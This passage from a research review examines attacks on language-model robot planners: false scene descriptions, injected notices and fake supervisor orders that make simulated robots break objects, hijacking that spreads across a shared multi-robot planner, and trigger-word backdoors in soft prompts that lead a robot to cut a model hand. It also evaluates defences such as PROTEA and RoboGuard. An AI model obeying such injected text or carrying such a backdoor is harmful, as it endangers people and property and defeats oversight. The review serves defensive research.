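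*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tests false data introduced one step closer to the sensor. The robot's own software passed fabricated readings for a LiDAR, a laser range sensor, into the state text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then produced the attacker's chosen command in all 90 runs, including 30 in which the robot stopped although the text showed a clear path ahead. Dorzhiev calls the 100% rate expected, since nothing checked the readings against another source, and notes that an attacker with this access could also have driven the robot directly. The experiment used no live sensor data, even from the simulator.

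Restricting the analysis to tasks that the robot could already do leaves small samples. On VoxPoser, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed only 25.33% of the users' tasks, or about 38 runs. False facts produced the attacker's outcome in 16 of these, commands in 13 and one of the jailbreak prompts in 15. These differences are too small to rank the attacks on that system. The rates also exclude the other 112 runs, where the tasks were presumably harder.

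In the control runs on ProgPrompt, harmless text in the style of the commands cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success on the user's task from 45.33% to 18%, while harmless text in the style of the false facts left it at 46%. With Qwen-3.6-Plus, the harmless fact-style text raised success from 30% to 50.67%. The style of the added text clearly affects ProgPrompt even when the content is harmless, so style may explain some of the difference between commands and false facts.

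Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a real humanoid robot. The user told it to walk a set route once and return to its starting point. It did so when the planner was given the true state, but with the false state it left the route partway and walked towards a computer. The planner received no camera images, and the researchers wrote the state text by hand for both runs. The demonstration therefore shows that a false description can move a physical robot, as expected when the planner depends on that description, but not that an attacker could get the false description into the robot. The paper doesn't report the number of trials.

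A robot planner that relies on a scene description is realistic enough. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes two physical robots, one that collects objects and one for farm work, whose language-model planner works from a structured snapshot of the state. In both robots, software fills the snapshot from sensor data, so an attacker would have to corrupt the sensors, the software or the stored snapshot.

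### When a changed plan counts as a hijack

A language model may word its plan differently from one run to the next, so a difference in wording is weak evidence that a false scene description changed the plan. The 2026 survey proposes stricter criteria, under which evaluators check whether the conditions that define the goal have changed, whether the plan replaces an essential subtask, and whether the order of the actions serves the attacker's aim. They also check whether the robot can execute the plan and whether execution produces the final state the attacker wanted.

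The tomato example meets these criteria because the goal has changed from holding the bread to holding the tomato, the robot can carry out the plan, and it ends up with the tomato in its gripper. A plan that takes a longer route to the bread does not qualify. Most of the failed missions in the PINA navigation tests don't qualify either, because the attacker had no destination in mind. Those missions are sabotage, which can be just as dangerous, but they don't show that an attacker can choose where the robot goes.

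The survey doesn't specify how many of the criteria a plan must meet, so a study could count an attack as successful because one subtask changed, even if the robot never moved. ESTI-Bench avoids this problem by reporting the plan and the outcome separately, which the survey also recommends. This agreement is expected, since all seven of the survey's authors also worked on ESTI. Outside researchers have not yet tested whether these criteria suit other attacks.

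Evaluators also need to test the planner without the attack. The models that turned on the shower instead of a washing machine replaced the main subtask with another executable action, even though there was no attacker. Without a clean run for comparison, an evaluator could easily mistake that error for a hijack.

### Checking the facts

Liu and colleagues tested no defences. Eight of the 61 defence studies in the survey deal with the robot's state, and the survey finds that researchers more often use the state to judge safety than examine how someone could corrupt it. RoboGuard, for example, combines formal safety rules with the system's state. Even a flawless checker of this kind can approve the wrong plan if the state is false. A rule against picking up knives won't stop the robot from picking one up if the knife is listed as a spoon.

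The survey recommends recording where each fact came from and when, and comparing facts across sensors and over time. Small experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues provide a little evidence for comparing sources. Models invented fewer objects when they received an image of the scene as well as its description. But nobody was attacking those models, and using an image exposes the planner to hostile signs again.

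Observing the scene again can also help correct false descriptions. *Ego2World* (2026) tests planners that act on their own record of a kitchen, while the simulator keeps the true state separately and uses it to judge success. If the planner needs an object that the robot hasn't observed for a set number of steps, the robot goes back to look before it acts. A fresh observation would correct a record that an attacker had altered in storage, but it would not help if the attacker controlled the software that turns observations into text, because the new record would also be false.

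Checks after an action have the same problem. The robots in *Agentic AI for Robot Control* compare the result of each action with their state snapshot and replan if something has gone wrong. This catches a failed grasp, but if a corrupted snapshot still lists the tomato as bread, the check will find the "bread" in the gripper and pass.

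## One injected notice in a team of simulated robots

When several robots share one planner, hostile text in one robot's observations can change what the others do. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested this on LLaMAR, which uses a language model to plan household chores for a team of robots. All tests took place in one kitchen in the AI2-THOR simulator.

### One planner for the whole team

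LLaMAR splits planning among several modules, each a separate call to the language model. The Planner turns the user's task into subtasks, the Actor chooses the next action for every robot, and the Verifier judges which subtasks are finished. The original design also has a module that suggests corrections after a failure, but the code used in the tests leaves it out.

One model, the Actor, chooses the actions of all three robots (Alice, Bob and Charlie). Its prompt normally lists all their observations in a fixed order, and its answer contains one action for each robot. The paper describes contamination spreading from robot to robot, which can happen without any messages between them because the same model reads the hostile text and writes every robot's action.

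All three modules read the task, so hostile text in it reaches the Planner, which can write the attacker's steps into the list of subtasks. The Actor then follows that list, and the Verifier tracks its progress. According to the paper's main explanation, only the Actor reads the observations. Hostile text in the observations can change the next action, but the Planner keeps producing subtasks for the user's chore, which bring the robot back to it.

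The paper is inconsistent about this. Its diagram shows all three modules reading the observations, and in its last experiments the Planner did turn text from Alice's observations into subtasks. The two entry points may differ less than the explanation suggests.

For direct injection, Nagaraja and colleagues added text to the task, as an attacker with access to a task queue could. Their indirect injection stood for something like a printed notice on the counter, but LLaMAR can't read text in pictures, so they added the words to its written observations. They call their success rates an upper bound because a real camera would misread some signs. But their wordings were fixed, and an attacker who tuned the text, as the CHAI team did, might succeed more often. The system had no filters for hostile input.

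The user's tasks were to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge; to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge; and to slice bread, lettuce, a tomato and an egg. The attacker's goal was either the two-step task of breaking the mug and the egg or the longer task of picking up a knife, opening the microwave, putting the knife inside and closing the door.

Each run lasted at most 30 steps. Most conditions had five runs, so a single run could move a rate by 20 percentage points. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, because the models behind the original LLaMAR were no longer available. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same text would work on a large model from 2026.

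### Eighty runs with one robot

The first phase used one robot and the food task, which the robot completed in 7 of 10 attack-free runs. Nagaraja and colleagues then ran 80 attacks. They classified 44 as full hijacks, in which the attacker's goal succeeded and the user's task failed. In 10 runs, both the attacker's goal and the user's task succeeded. The robot resisted the attack and finished the user's task in 6 runs, and achieved neither goal in the remaining 20.

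The 10 runs in which both goals succeeded are the hardest to notice. If the household checks only whether the food is in the fridge, these runs pass, even though the robot broke a mug. To catch them, a monitor would have to look for actions nobody requested or for changes elsewhere in the kitchen.

The labels overstate how often the attacker's whole goal was completed, because they also count partly completed goals. The paper's attack success rate is more informative. It is the average of c/m over the runs, where m is the number of steps in the goal and c is the number the robot completes. For the four-step goal, the labels count 19 of 30 runs as successes for the attacker, but the average scores imply that the knife ended up in a closed microwave in at most seven.

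Two of the 10 runs labelled "both completed" had the four-step goal. Neither can have been among those seven, because they came from conditions in which all five runs together completed at most three of the attacker's steps. Some failures of the user's task would also have happened without the attack, since the robot failed in 3 of 10 runs when there was none.

The researchers tried five ways of framing the hostile text. The table shows the results for the shorter goal. Each framing had ten runs, five through each entry point. The framing with the false fridge fault had its own goal, to get the food into the bin.

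| Framing | Attack success | Share of food put in the fridge | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.35 | 0.73 | 7 of 10 |
| Fake order from a supervisor | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| False safety notice | 0.65 | 0.37 | 2 of 10 |
| False fridge fault | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Commands in the simulator's format | 0.65 | 0.50 | 3 of 10 |

The fake order completely stopped the user's task but achieved only half of the attacker's goal. Nagaraja and colleagues think the robot changed course before it had seen enough of the kitchen to find the second object. With the safety notice, the robot explored longer, broke more, and returned to the food in every run.

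The false fridge fault resembles the false facts in ESTI, but the notice also included an instruction. The robot stopped using the fridge but almost never put the food in the bin, so it achieved neither goal in nine of ten runs. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants the chore to fail.

The entry point mattered mainly for the plain instruction, which scored 0.50 in the task and 0.20 in the observations. For the fake order, the safety notice and the formatted commands, the two scores differed by at most 0.10. The model seems to have given less weight to an unexplained order in the observations, but small changes in how the order was presented removed most of that protection.

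### Why the longer goal was harder

Mean attack success across the fake order, the safety notice and the formatted commands fell from 0.63 for the two-step goal to 0.15 for the four-step goal when the attacks were injected through the observations, but only from 0.57 to 0.45 when they were injected through the task. On the four-step goal, the formatted commands showed the largest difference, with a success rate of 0.60 through the task and 0.05 through the observations.

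Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the Planner. The robot can't put the knife in the microwave before opening the door, so it has to follow the attacker's sequence over several calls to the model. If the hostile text is in the task, the Planner can turn that sequence into subtasks and keep it. If only the Actor sees the text, nothing else in the system maintains the sequence. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the Planner not reading the observations, and the paper contradicts itself on that point.

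The goals also differ in more than length. For the shorter goal, the robot can break the mug and the egg in either order, and breaking just one still scores 0.5. The longer goal involves other objects, and the robot can't complete most of it without finding the knife. A fairer test of length would use a two-step and a four-step goal with the same objects.

Once the Actor tried one of the attacker's steps, the step nearly always worked. The average gap between attempted and completed steps was 0.02 for the shorter goal, whereas Liu and colleagues found that about half of the plans changed by ESTI failed at execution. The two gaps are not directly comparable because ESTI-Bench scores a whole plan, while LLaMAR chooses one action at a time, so a step the robot never reaches counts as not attempted. Breaking a mug also takes little preparation. The paper reports that the simulator blocked only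 one attempted step in the dataset, but its detailed results imply about five more blocked steps for the longer goal.

### The mug that never reaches the fridge

An attack does more lasting damage when it targets something the user needs. In the tableware task, the robot has to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge, and the attacker wants the mug broken. If the mug is broken before delivery, the robot can complete at most 2/3 of the task. In general, destroying k of n items before delivery limits completion to (n − k)/n.

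The mug broke in 19 of 20 attacked runs, always before the robot tried to put it in the fridge. In all five runs with the safety notice in the observations, the robot broke the mug, then returned to its chore and put away the plate and the bowl, completing exactly two thirds of the chore. Extra steps can help a robot that has only lost time catch up, but they couldn't complete this chore because the mug was broken.

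Without an attack, the robot put away 60% of the tableware on average and finished the task in 4 of 10 runs. With the notice in the observations, the average was slightly higher, at 67%, but the robot never finished the task, so the average alone would not reveal the sabotage. Other attacks were much more visible in the average, which fell to 20% with the same notice in the task text and to zero with the fake order.

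The slicing task requires the robot to slice the egg, and the attacker wants it broken, so the cap should be three quarters. But a gap in AI2-THOR's physics allows a robot to slice a broken egg. With the safety notice in the observations, the robot finished the task in 4 of 5 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without an attack. This apparent benefit depends on the gap in the physics, and Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that the notice drew the robot's attention to the egg early.

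The fake order also worked better during this task, with an attack success of 0.90 compared with 0.50 on the food task. Slicing required the robot to visit more of the kitchen, including where the egg was. A robot whose chore takes it to more places may be more likely to come across whatever the attacker wants it to damage.

### How Alice's notice reached Bob

For the team tests, Nagaraja and colleagues returned to the food task and put the safety notice in the observations of some robots but not others. They chose this framing because robots tended to resume their work afterwards, which made it easier to see which robot did what. The table shows the main two-robot results, with five runs per row. "Hostile actions" are attempts to break the mug or the egg, including repeated attempts.

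| Who received the notice | Alice's hostile actions per run | Bob's hostile actions per run | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Alice only | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Bob only | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0 of 5 |
| Both | 2.4 | 7.2 | 3 of 5 |

When only Alice received the notice, Bob took at least one hostile action in every run, but Alice took none when only Bob received it. The attack success rate was 0.80 in both cases. In teams of three, a notice to Alice affected Bob and Charlie in 60% of runs each, while a notice to Charlie affected neither Alice nor Bob.

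The paper attributes this to the order of the robots in the prompt. Alice's observations come first, so the model has already read her notice when it writes Bob's action. When the notice is in Bob's observations, the paper argues, the model writes Alice's action before it reads the notice. This second claim can't be right if a single call produces both actions, because the model receives the whole prompt, including Bob's notice, before it writes Alice's action.

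Alternatively, the model may tend to give the extra job to a robot further down the list. Bob took most of the hostile actions whichever robot received the notice, and even when both did. Bob may also have had more time to spare. In three-robot runs without an attack, Alice averaged 19.8 actions towards the user's task and Bob 13.4. The study did not test swapping the robots' places in the prompt, which would help separate the effect of order from the effects of workload and position in the kitchen.

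The one-way pattern is probably real, since Alice took no hostile action in any of the ten runs in which only the last robot received the notice. The 100% rate for Bob is less certain, because the notice affected Bob in only three of five runs when the researchers later repeated the Alice-only test. That repeat also weakens their suggestion that each robot's risk falls as the team grows, since it gave 60% with two robots as well.

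The researchers recommend putting robots that handle untrusted text at the end of the list. Their figures suggest that this might keep the hostile actions to one robot but would not prevent the damage. When the notice was in Bob's observations, the robots broke just as much and never finished the user's task.

The damage from Alice's notice could also be hard to trace afterwards, because Bob did most of the breaking while Alice averaged 23.6 actions towards the chore and seemed to be working normally. An owner who looked only at the robots' behaviour might take Bob out of service and leave the notice on the counter. Nagaraja and colleagues propose a monitor that traces each action back to the input that led to it, but they haven't built one.

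A team can also carry out both its assigned task and the injected goal more easily than a single robot can, because one member can keep working while another does the damage. By the paper's generous count, both goals succeeded in 13 of 30 attacked team runs. With the same notice and task, a single robot achieved both in at most 2 of 10 runs.

### A separate call for each robot

As a possible defence, Nagaraja and colleagues changed the Actor to make a separate call for each robot, containing only that robot's observations and state. They put the notice in Alice's observations again and compared this design with the original, which showed every robot's observations to the same call.

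The notice affected Bob in three of five runs with the shared call and in none with separate calls. With separate calls, Alice's hostile actions rose from 0.8 to 4.4 per run, and the team's attack success fell from 0.90 to 0.50. In teams of three, neither Bob nor Charlie took a hostile action in five runs with separate calls.

Three out of five shared-call runs against none out of five separated runs is weak evidence that separation helps, since a split at least that favourable to the defence would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Adding the earlier batch of shared-call runs makes it eight out of ten against none out of five. A split at least that favourable would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the separation very likely did help.

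Using separate calls doesn't make any individual robot harder to fool. When both robots received the notice, Bob took hostile actions in every run under either design. The modules also still shared the task, subtasks and memory. In three of the five runs with separate calls, the Planner picked up the notice from Alice's observations and added subtasks about breaking things to the list that Bob's call received. The Actor did not follow them when it chose Bob's actions, perhaps because the original task was still to put the food away.

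The researchers then tried 11 different wordings, once each, to get around the separation. Seven targeted the subtasks, and all of them changed the Planner's list, but none led Bob to break anything. The other four targeted the shared memory. The closest any of these came to making Bob break something was a run in which he stood idle, waiting for somebody to destroy the egg.

The twelfth variant presented the damage as a way to protect the food that Bob was putting away, so the attacker's goal no longer conflicted with the user's. It succeeded in its trial run and in one of five repeats. The false claim entered the shared memory in all five repeats, and in four it appeared in the model's stated reasons for Bob's actions. Most of those actions were still right for the chore.

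In the repeat where the attack worked, Bob finished the chore at step 13 and broke the egg at step 26. In two other repeats, the chore was done by step 10, and Bob spent the remaining time on harmless activity such as opening drawers. Ending the run as soon as the task is complete would probably remove this opportunity to do harm. Giving each robot a separate memory would stop the claim from spreading the way it did, but the robots would lose a way to share what they had learned about the kitchen. The researchers tested neither change.

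### Teams in which every robot has its own model

Giving each robot its own model removes the shared prompt, but the robots then have to coordinate through messages. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such teams in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, three months before the LLaMAR paper appeared. Nagaraja and colleagues' claim to be first is therefore true, at most, of prompt injection into a shared planner.

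In the earlier study, the attacker talks to one robot, mostly using jailbreak prompts, and that robot passes the attacker's aims on to its teammates. The scenarios were a warehouse patrol, a hospital and an escort for hazardous cargo. The fastest attack compromised the whole team in three rounds of messages. The researchers mostly used GPT-3.5-turbo but also included GPT-5.1, a much newer model than the one in the LLaMAR tests.

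A robot may refuse a stranger's request but accept the same claim when a teammate reports it, which makes messages between robots a good route for an attack. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, tested this in three kinds of team. Where robots spoke directly to one another, the first robot endorsed the attacker's claim 96.7% of the time, and unsafe actions always followed that endorsement. The attack also worked on the two kinds of team with a central planner. When the planner supplied an initial plan for the robots to discuss, unsafe actions succeeded up to 97.8% of the time. When the planner collected the robots' feedback and revised the plan itself, the attack triggered 88.3% of the unsafe actions that the researchers had defined.

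They left out teams in which a single planner controls every robot, as LLaMAR does, because the robots in such teams don't exchange messages that could spread a claim. The LLaMAR results suggest that these teams need testing too, since a claim can also spread through the shared prompt.

Their defence checks where a claim came from and what evidence supports it before other robots can use it. This cut the violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%. A similar check on LLaMAR's shared memory might have stopped the claim about the egg, since nothing in Bob's own observations supported it. The check would help less if the notice appeared in Bob's observations, because the notice itself may be the only evidence to check.

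## A planner trained to respond to a trigger word

An attacker can plant a backdoor during a planner's training so that a particular word later redirects the robot, even when the scene description is true and the instruction contains no hostile command. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University did this to household planners. The group presented the attack and a defence called PROTEA at IROS 2026, a robotics conference.

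### How the backdoor gets in

Robot makers often use a general-purpose language model on someone else's server and adapt it to their robot with a small add-on. In MuTRAP, the add-on is a soft prompt, a list of learned numbers that enters the model together with the user's words. It works much like a standing instruction, but people can't read it.

Al Nahian and colleagues write the normal plan as y = F(P ⊕ x), where F is the model on the server, P is the soft prompt, x is the task, and ⊕ means joining the inputs. When a trigger, τ, follows the task, the model instead produces the attacker's plan, y_t = F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ). The backdoor is entirely in P and the attacker never alters F, so inspecting the server's model would reveal nothing wrong.

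The attacker either supplies the training examples or is the contractor who trains the soft prompt. Most of the examples pair an ordinary task with an ordinary plan, and the rest pair a task plus a trigger with a harmful plan. The trained planner learns to produce harmful plans when the trigger is present and ordinary plans otherwise, so a robot maker who tests it on ordinary chores sees only ordinary plans.

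Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) warn that attackers could also plant backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for a model, and distribute the adapters through open repositories.

The attacker also has to get the trigger into the instruction once the robot is in use. Users are unlikely to say "herical", one of the paper's triggers, by accident. But an attacker with access to the shared household app could add it to the entry about the bread, where it would look like a typo. A trigger doesn't have to mean anything, so a filter for commands or false facts would miss it.

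The MuTRAP planner receives only the name of the task, without a description of the scene. The attacker therefore has to choose the harmful plan during training and guess what the kitchen will contain.

### The apple and the hand

The demonstration used a robot arm on a wheeled Segway base, with a camera overhead. The table held toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a model hand. The instruction was "serve apple" followed by the trigger. The robot found the apple, picked it up, put it on the board, found the knife and grabbed it, and its sixth step was to cut the hand.

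The first five steps are what a person would expect from a robot about to slice an apple, so someone watching would have no reason to intervene until the knife moved towards the hand.

Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* describes a version in which the user asks the robot to cut the apple and the trigger is "CF". Without those two letters, the robot cuts the apple. In the team's video, according to Popular Science, the apple is on the board next to the hand when the robot targets the hand. Al Nahian and colleagues present this as a demonstration and do not report the number of trials.

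### What the success rates count

The main experiment covered seven open models, each with two triggers. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Accuracy without a trigger | Attack success, first trigger | Attack success, second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J-6B | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
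| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 99.8 | 97.3 | 98.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 99.4 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

Attack success is measured at the planning level, as the share of the attacker's steps that appear in the plan. If the steps are to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand, a plan with two of them scores two thirds. The paper shows a triggered plan running in the VirtualHome simulator but reports no execution-level rate for triggered plans. About half of the plans that ESTI changed failed at execution, and a fixed plan written without seeing the kitchen could easily fail more often.

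The "accuracy" column measures only whether the attacker's harmful steps stay out of the plan when there is no trigger. A planner could therefore score 100% even if its plans were wrong in other ways, such as putting the bread in the washing machine.

The team ran plans made without the trigger word for six chores in VirtualHome, using five of the models, to check that the planners still worked normally. Every model's average success rate was slightly or moderately higher with the backdoor than without it. Llama 2's, for example, was 70.7% with the backdoor and 68.8% without.

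The averages don't show how much the results changed on some individual chores. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B fell from 73.8% to 36.9% on "pet cat", and Llama 2 rose from 4.7% to 50.8% on "watch TV". With at least 65 samples per chore, changes this large are not sampling noise, but they may only reflect normal variation between training runs. The paper doesn't report a second clean run, which would settle this. In any case, a customer has no clean version of the planner for comparison and would probably attribute a poor result to an ordinary weakness.

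All seven models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and old by 2026 standards. The team could not test proprietary models because it could not train them this way. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that reasoning ability made the two DeepSeek models slightly more resistant, but a difference of one or two points is weak evidence.

### Many triggers, and how to look for them

An attacker who always uses the same odd word may arouse suspicion, so the team also trained planners with 10 and 20 triggers. In another test, two triggers led to different plans, one to cut a hand and one to put a cat on a lit stove. Each attack succeeded 99.1% of the time.

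The choice of trigger words mattered when a model had many triggers. The team compared triggers it had optimized for the model with triggers taken from earlier studies or picked at random. With 10 triggers on GPT2-Large, the weakest optimized trigger succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the weakest of the others.

The larger difference was in false triggers, where an unrelated word sets off the harmful plan. With the unoptimized triggers, this happened in 71.6% of cases, apparently because the model had learned to respond to almost any extra word. People would soon notice such a backdoor. With the optimized triggers, the rate was 2.5%, and with 20 of them it was 1.6%.

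Even those low rates could help a tester. The optimized triggers are two tokens long and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a tester can't try all of the roughly 2.5 billion candidates. But a tester who added unrelated words to 100 chores would have roughly an 80% to 92% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan, if the trials were independent. That assumption is very uncertain because the paper doesn't say how many different words the team tried. The paper also doesn't report the false-trigger rate for the two-trigger planners.

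Researchers have built tools that search for triggers more systematically. The notice for the Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a practical scanner for hidden backdoors in language models. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that many independent triggers weaken the statistical signal that such tools look for. This is plausible, but they did not run a scanner on their planners.

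They also discuss masking parts of the instruction to see whether the plan changes. If "serve apple" leads to a sliced apple and "serve apple herical" to a sliced hand, the last word is clearly the trigger. This could work, but if there are several triggers, the robot might need to repeat the check for every instruction, which would slow it down. They left all testing of defences to later work.

### Judging a step by what came before it

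*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a safety judge, which examines the plan the planner produces instead of looking for the trigger. It can therefore be used against plans that went wrong for any reason, including a backdoor, a jailbreak or an unintentional mistake.

The main example is a plan for serving coffee with extra steps inserted. The robot puts somebody's medicine in a cardboard box and later drops the box in the bin. Throwing away a cardboard box is normally harmless, and so is putting medicine in one. A judge has to connect the two steps to see that the robot is throwing away the medicine.

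PROTEA first cuts the description of the home down to the objects that matter to the plan. It then goes through the plan one action at a time, giving the judge the current action, the list of valid actions, the current description of the objects and the history of earlier actions. The judge labels each action "malicious" or "not malicious".

If the answer is "not malicious", another call to a language model predicts how the action will change the home, and PROTEA updates its record. After the first part of the coffee plan, the record shows that the medicine is inside the box. When the judge reaches the step that puts the box in the bin, it has the information it needs to stop the robot.

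This depends on the record containing the right facts from the start. In an example prompt on the project page for *PROTEA*, the entry for a kitchen cabinet lists a knife as "close" to it, and only the knife's own entry places it inside the cabinet. If the medicine was in the box before the plan began and no step mentions it, the filter might remove the only entry that places the medicine in the box. The judge would then see only that the robot is throwing away a cardboard box.

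In the paper's demonstration, a robot carries out the harmful plan, and the medicine ends up in the bin. The paper has no matching demonstration in which PROTEA stops the robot.

### Detection and false alarms

To measure detection, Altaweel and colleagues built HarmPlan, a set of household plans from VirtualHome. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours by hand and inserted them into harmless plans. In the easy cases, the harmful actions come one after another at the beginning or end of the plan. In the hard cases, at least five harmless steps separate them.

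The team compared PROTEA with a simpler judge that reads the whole plan and the full description of the home at once. The paper reports precision, the share of alarms that were justified, but no false-alarm rate. The last two columns below are therefore estimates, which assume that the 750 plans the team started from are the harmless ones among the set's 1,438. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan at once | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Harmless plans stopped, whole plan at once | Harmless plans stopped, PROTEA |
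|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0 | 92.4 | 9 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5 | 85.6 | 3 | 26 |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5 | 94.6 | 7 | 39 |

With these three models, checking step by step caught no more harmful plans than checking the whole plan at once, and it raised many more false alarms. A household that gave its robot 20 chores a day would have about four wrongly stopped with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and about eight with Grok-3-mini.

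The judges often flagged actions that looked suspicious only in isolation, such as walking towards a bin. They also flagged wasteful actions, such as turning on a second light or throwing away clean towels. Seeing one action at a time seems to have made them too quick to object.

PROTEA did help three weaker judges. Reading the whole plan at once, Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7% of the harmful plans, Mixtral-8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. All three did better when they saw only the relevant objects, and better still with the step-by-step record. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend either method for the stronger judges, and object filtering or PROTEA for the weaker ones.

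The hardest harm for all the judges to detect was the loss of important items such as keys, wallets and phones. The medicine in the box belongs to this category. PROTEA improved the weaker judges' results here too.

HarmPlan contains no plans from MuTRAP, so these figures don't measure how often PROTEA would stop a planner with a backdoor. PROTEA would probably catch "cut hand" because the step is so obviously harmful, but an attacker who knew about the judge could train the planner to produce a less obvious one.

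### What a language-model judge leaves open

Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy. If the planner's supplier also supplies the judge, the judge could contain a backdoor too. A robot maker could avoid this problem by using the server's model as the judge, without the supplier's soft prompt, since MuTRAP leaves that model clean.

False state text can still mislead a trustworthy judge, just as it can mislead a rule checker, because PROTEA starts its record from that text. A language model predicts the later entries, so the record can also diverge from what has happened in the kitchen.

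Stopping a harmful plan doesn't get the chore done. Altaweel and colleagues write that, in practice, the planner then makes a new plan under additional constraints. But the trigger is still in the instruction, so a planner with a backdoor may well produce another harmful plan. If that plan is stopped too, the attacker will have blocked the chore, even though nobody got hurt.

Al Nahian and colleagues suggest RoboGuard, which uses formal rules instead of a judge's opinion, as a possible defence against MuTRAP. However, a language model writes those rules for each situation. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested RoboGuard on harmful instructions, without backdoors, and traced every harmful plan that got through to a mistake in the rules. On one of the paper's two benchmarks, RoboGuard, another rule-based system and a judge that reads the whole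 plan all let some attacks through, and they handled only 16–20% of the tasks correctly.

PROTEA's judge also checks only for harm, so fetching a tomato instead of bread would not be grounds for it to stop the robot. Catching that substitution requires checking the robot's actions against what the user authorized.

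## Safe actions that the user did not authorize

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes catching harmless-looking substitutions, like the tomato for the bread, by comparing each of the robot's actions with an order that the user has signed. Its main example is a hospital robot that has to carry a package of medicine from the pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 by 14:30. The operator's order lets the robot use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors, but does not cover private offices, video recording, a different package or a different station.

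On the way, the robot's camera captures a printed notice stating that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The notice could be genuine, out of date, or an attack like CHAI's printed signs. The planner treats it as a change to the order and writes a new plan. The robot then drives to Station 103 without hitting anyone or going too fast.

A collision check compares the route with the obstacles around it, and a hazard check compares each step with a set of known dangers. This plan correctly passes both checks because the drive is safe. But it takes the medicine to the wrong station, which neither check can detect because neither has a record of the right one.

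### Safety and authorization as separate conditions

Chepuri and Srivastava write the safety condition as S(s, a) = 1, where s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings and a is the proposed action. An action is authorized if a ∈ Π_M(s, t), where Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that the mission M allows in state s at time t. Authorization depends on the state because an action can be allowed before the robot picks up the package and forbidden after delivery, and it depends on the time because orders expire.

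A plan is a hijacking of the kind they study if the robot can carry it out, every action in it is safe, and at least one action is unauthorized. The two conditions give four combinations:

| | Authorized | Not authorized |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Carrying the package down a clear corridor to Station 101 | Delivering the package to Station 103, or filming an empty corridor |
| Unsafe | Driving to Station 101 while a patient is standing in the way | Speeding into a private office with people in it |

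A robot that stands still because of a false warning is hard to place in this table. Stopping is usually safe, and it may also be authorized, because Chepuri and Srivastava suggest giving robots standing permission to stop in an emergency. The robot could meet both conditions and still leave the medicine in the corridor all afternoon. They list such false warnings as a form of hijacking, but a stop that the mission permits doesn't fit their definition. They treat useful progress as a third question, separate from safety and authorization.

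An attacker can stop a robot with false warnings. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested four vision-language models that made decisions for a simulated household robot. They added short warnings, such as a claim that a motor was overheating, to the transcript of the robot's microphone audio. When the system prompt included an instruction to trust the audio, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on the model.

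Two different warnings were usually better at stopping the robot than the same warning twice. With GPT-5-Nano, one warning stopped the robot 64.6% of the time, a repeated warning 69.4%, and two different warnings 96.7%. Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. That would be reasonable if the warnings had separate sources, but they all came from the same hidden loudspeaker.

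Steinberg and Gal also tried system prompts that made the models more sceptical. A prompt that called all audio unreliable cut the average stop rate from 67.6% to 11.7%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. With this prompt, Qwen3-VL rarely stopped outright but mostly spent its turn acknowledging the warning. The attack disrupted its work in 98% of trials, 31.5 percentage points more than without an attack. They did not test a physical robot.

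An authorization check would do little about any of this, because it can block a bad action without supplying a good one, which leaves the robot standing in the corridor.

### How RoboGuard checks for harm

RoboGuard is one of the best-tested safety checks for these planners. In its two-stage design, a language model interprets the safety rules, but ordinary software enforces them (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*).

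The robot's designer first writes general rules, which in the experiments were to respect people's privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A language model separate from the planner then works through the rules step by step, using the robot's current map, which lists the places the robot can go, the objects and people at each place, and the paths between them. The model writes specific constraints, such as a ban on driving to the spot where a person is standing, in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never A" or "A before B". The full safety specification is φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾, with one constraint for each rule.

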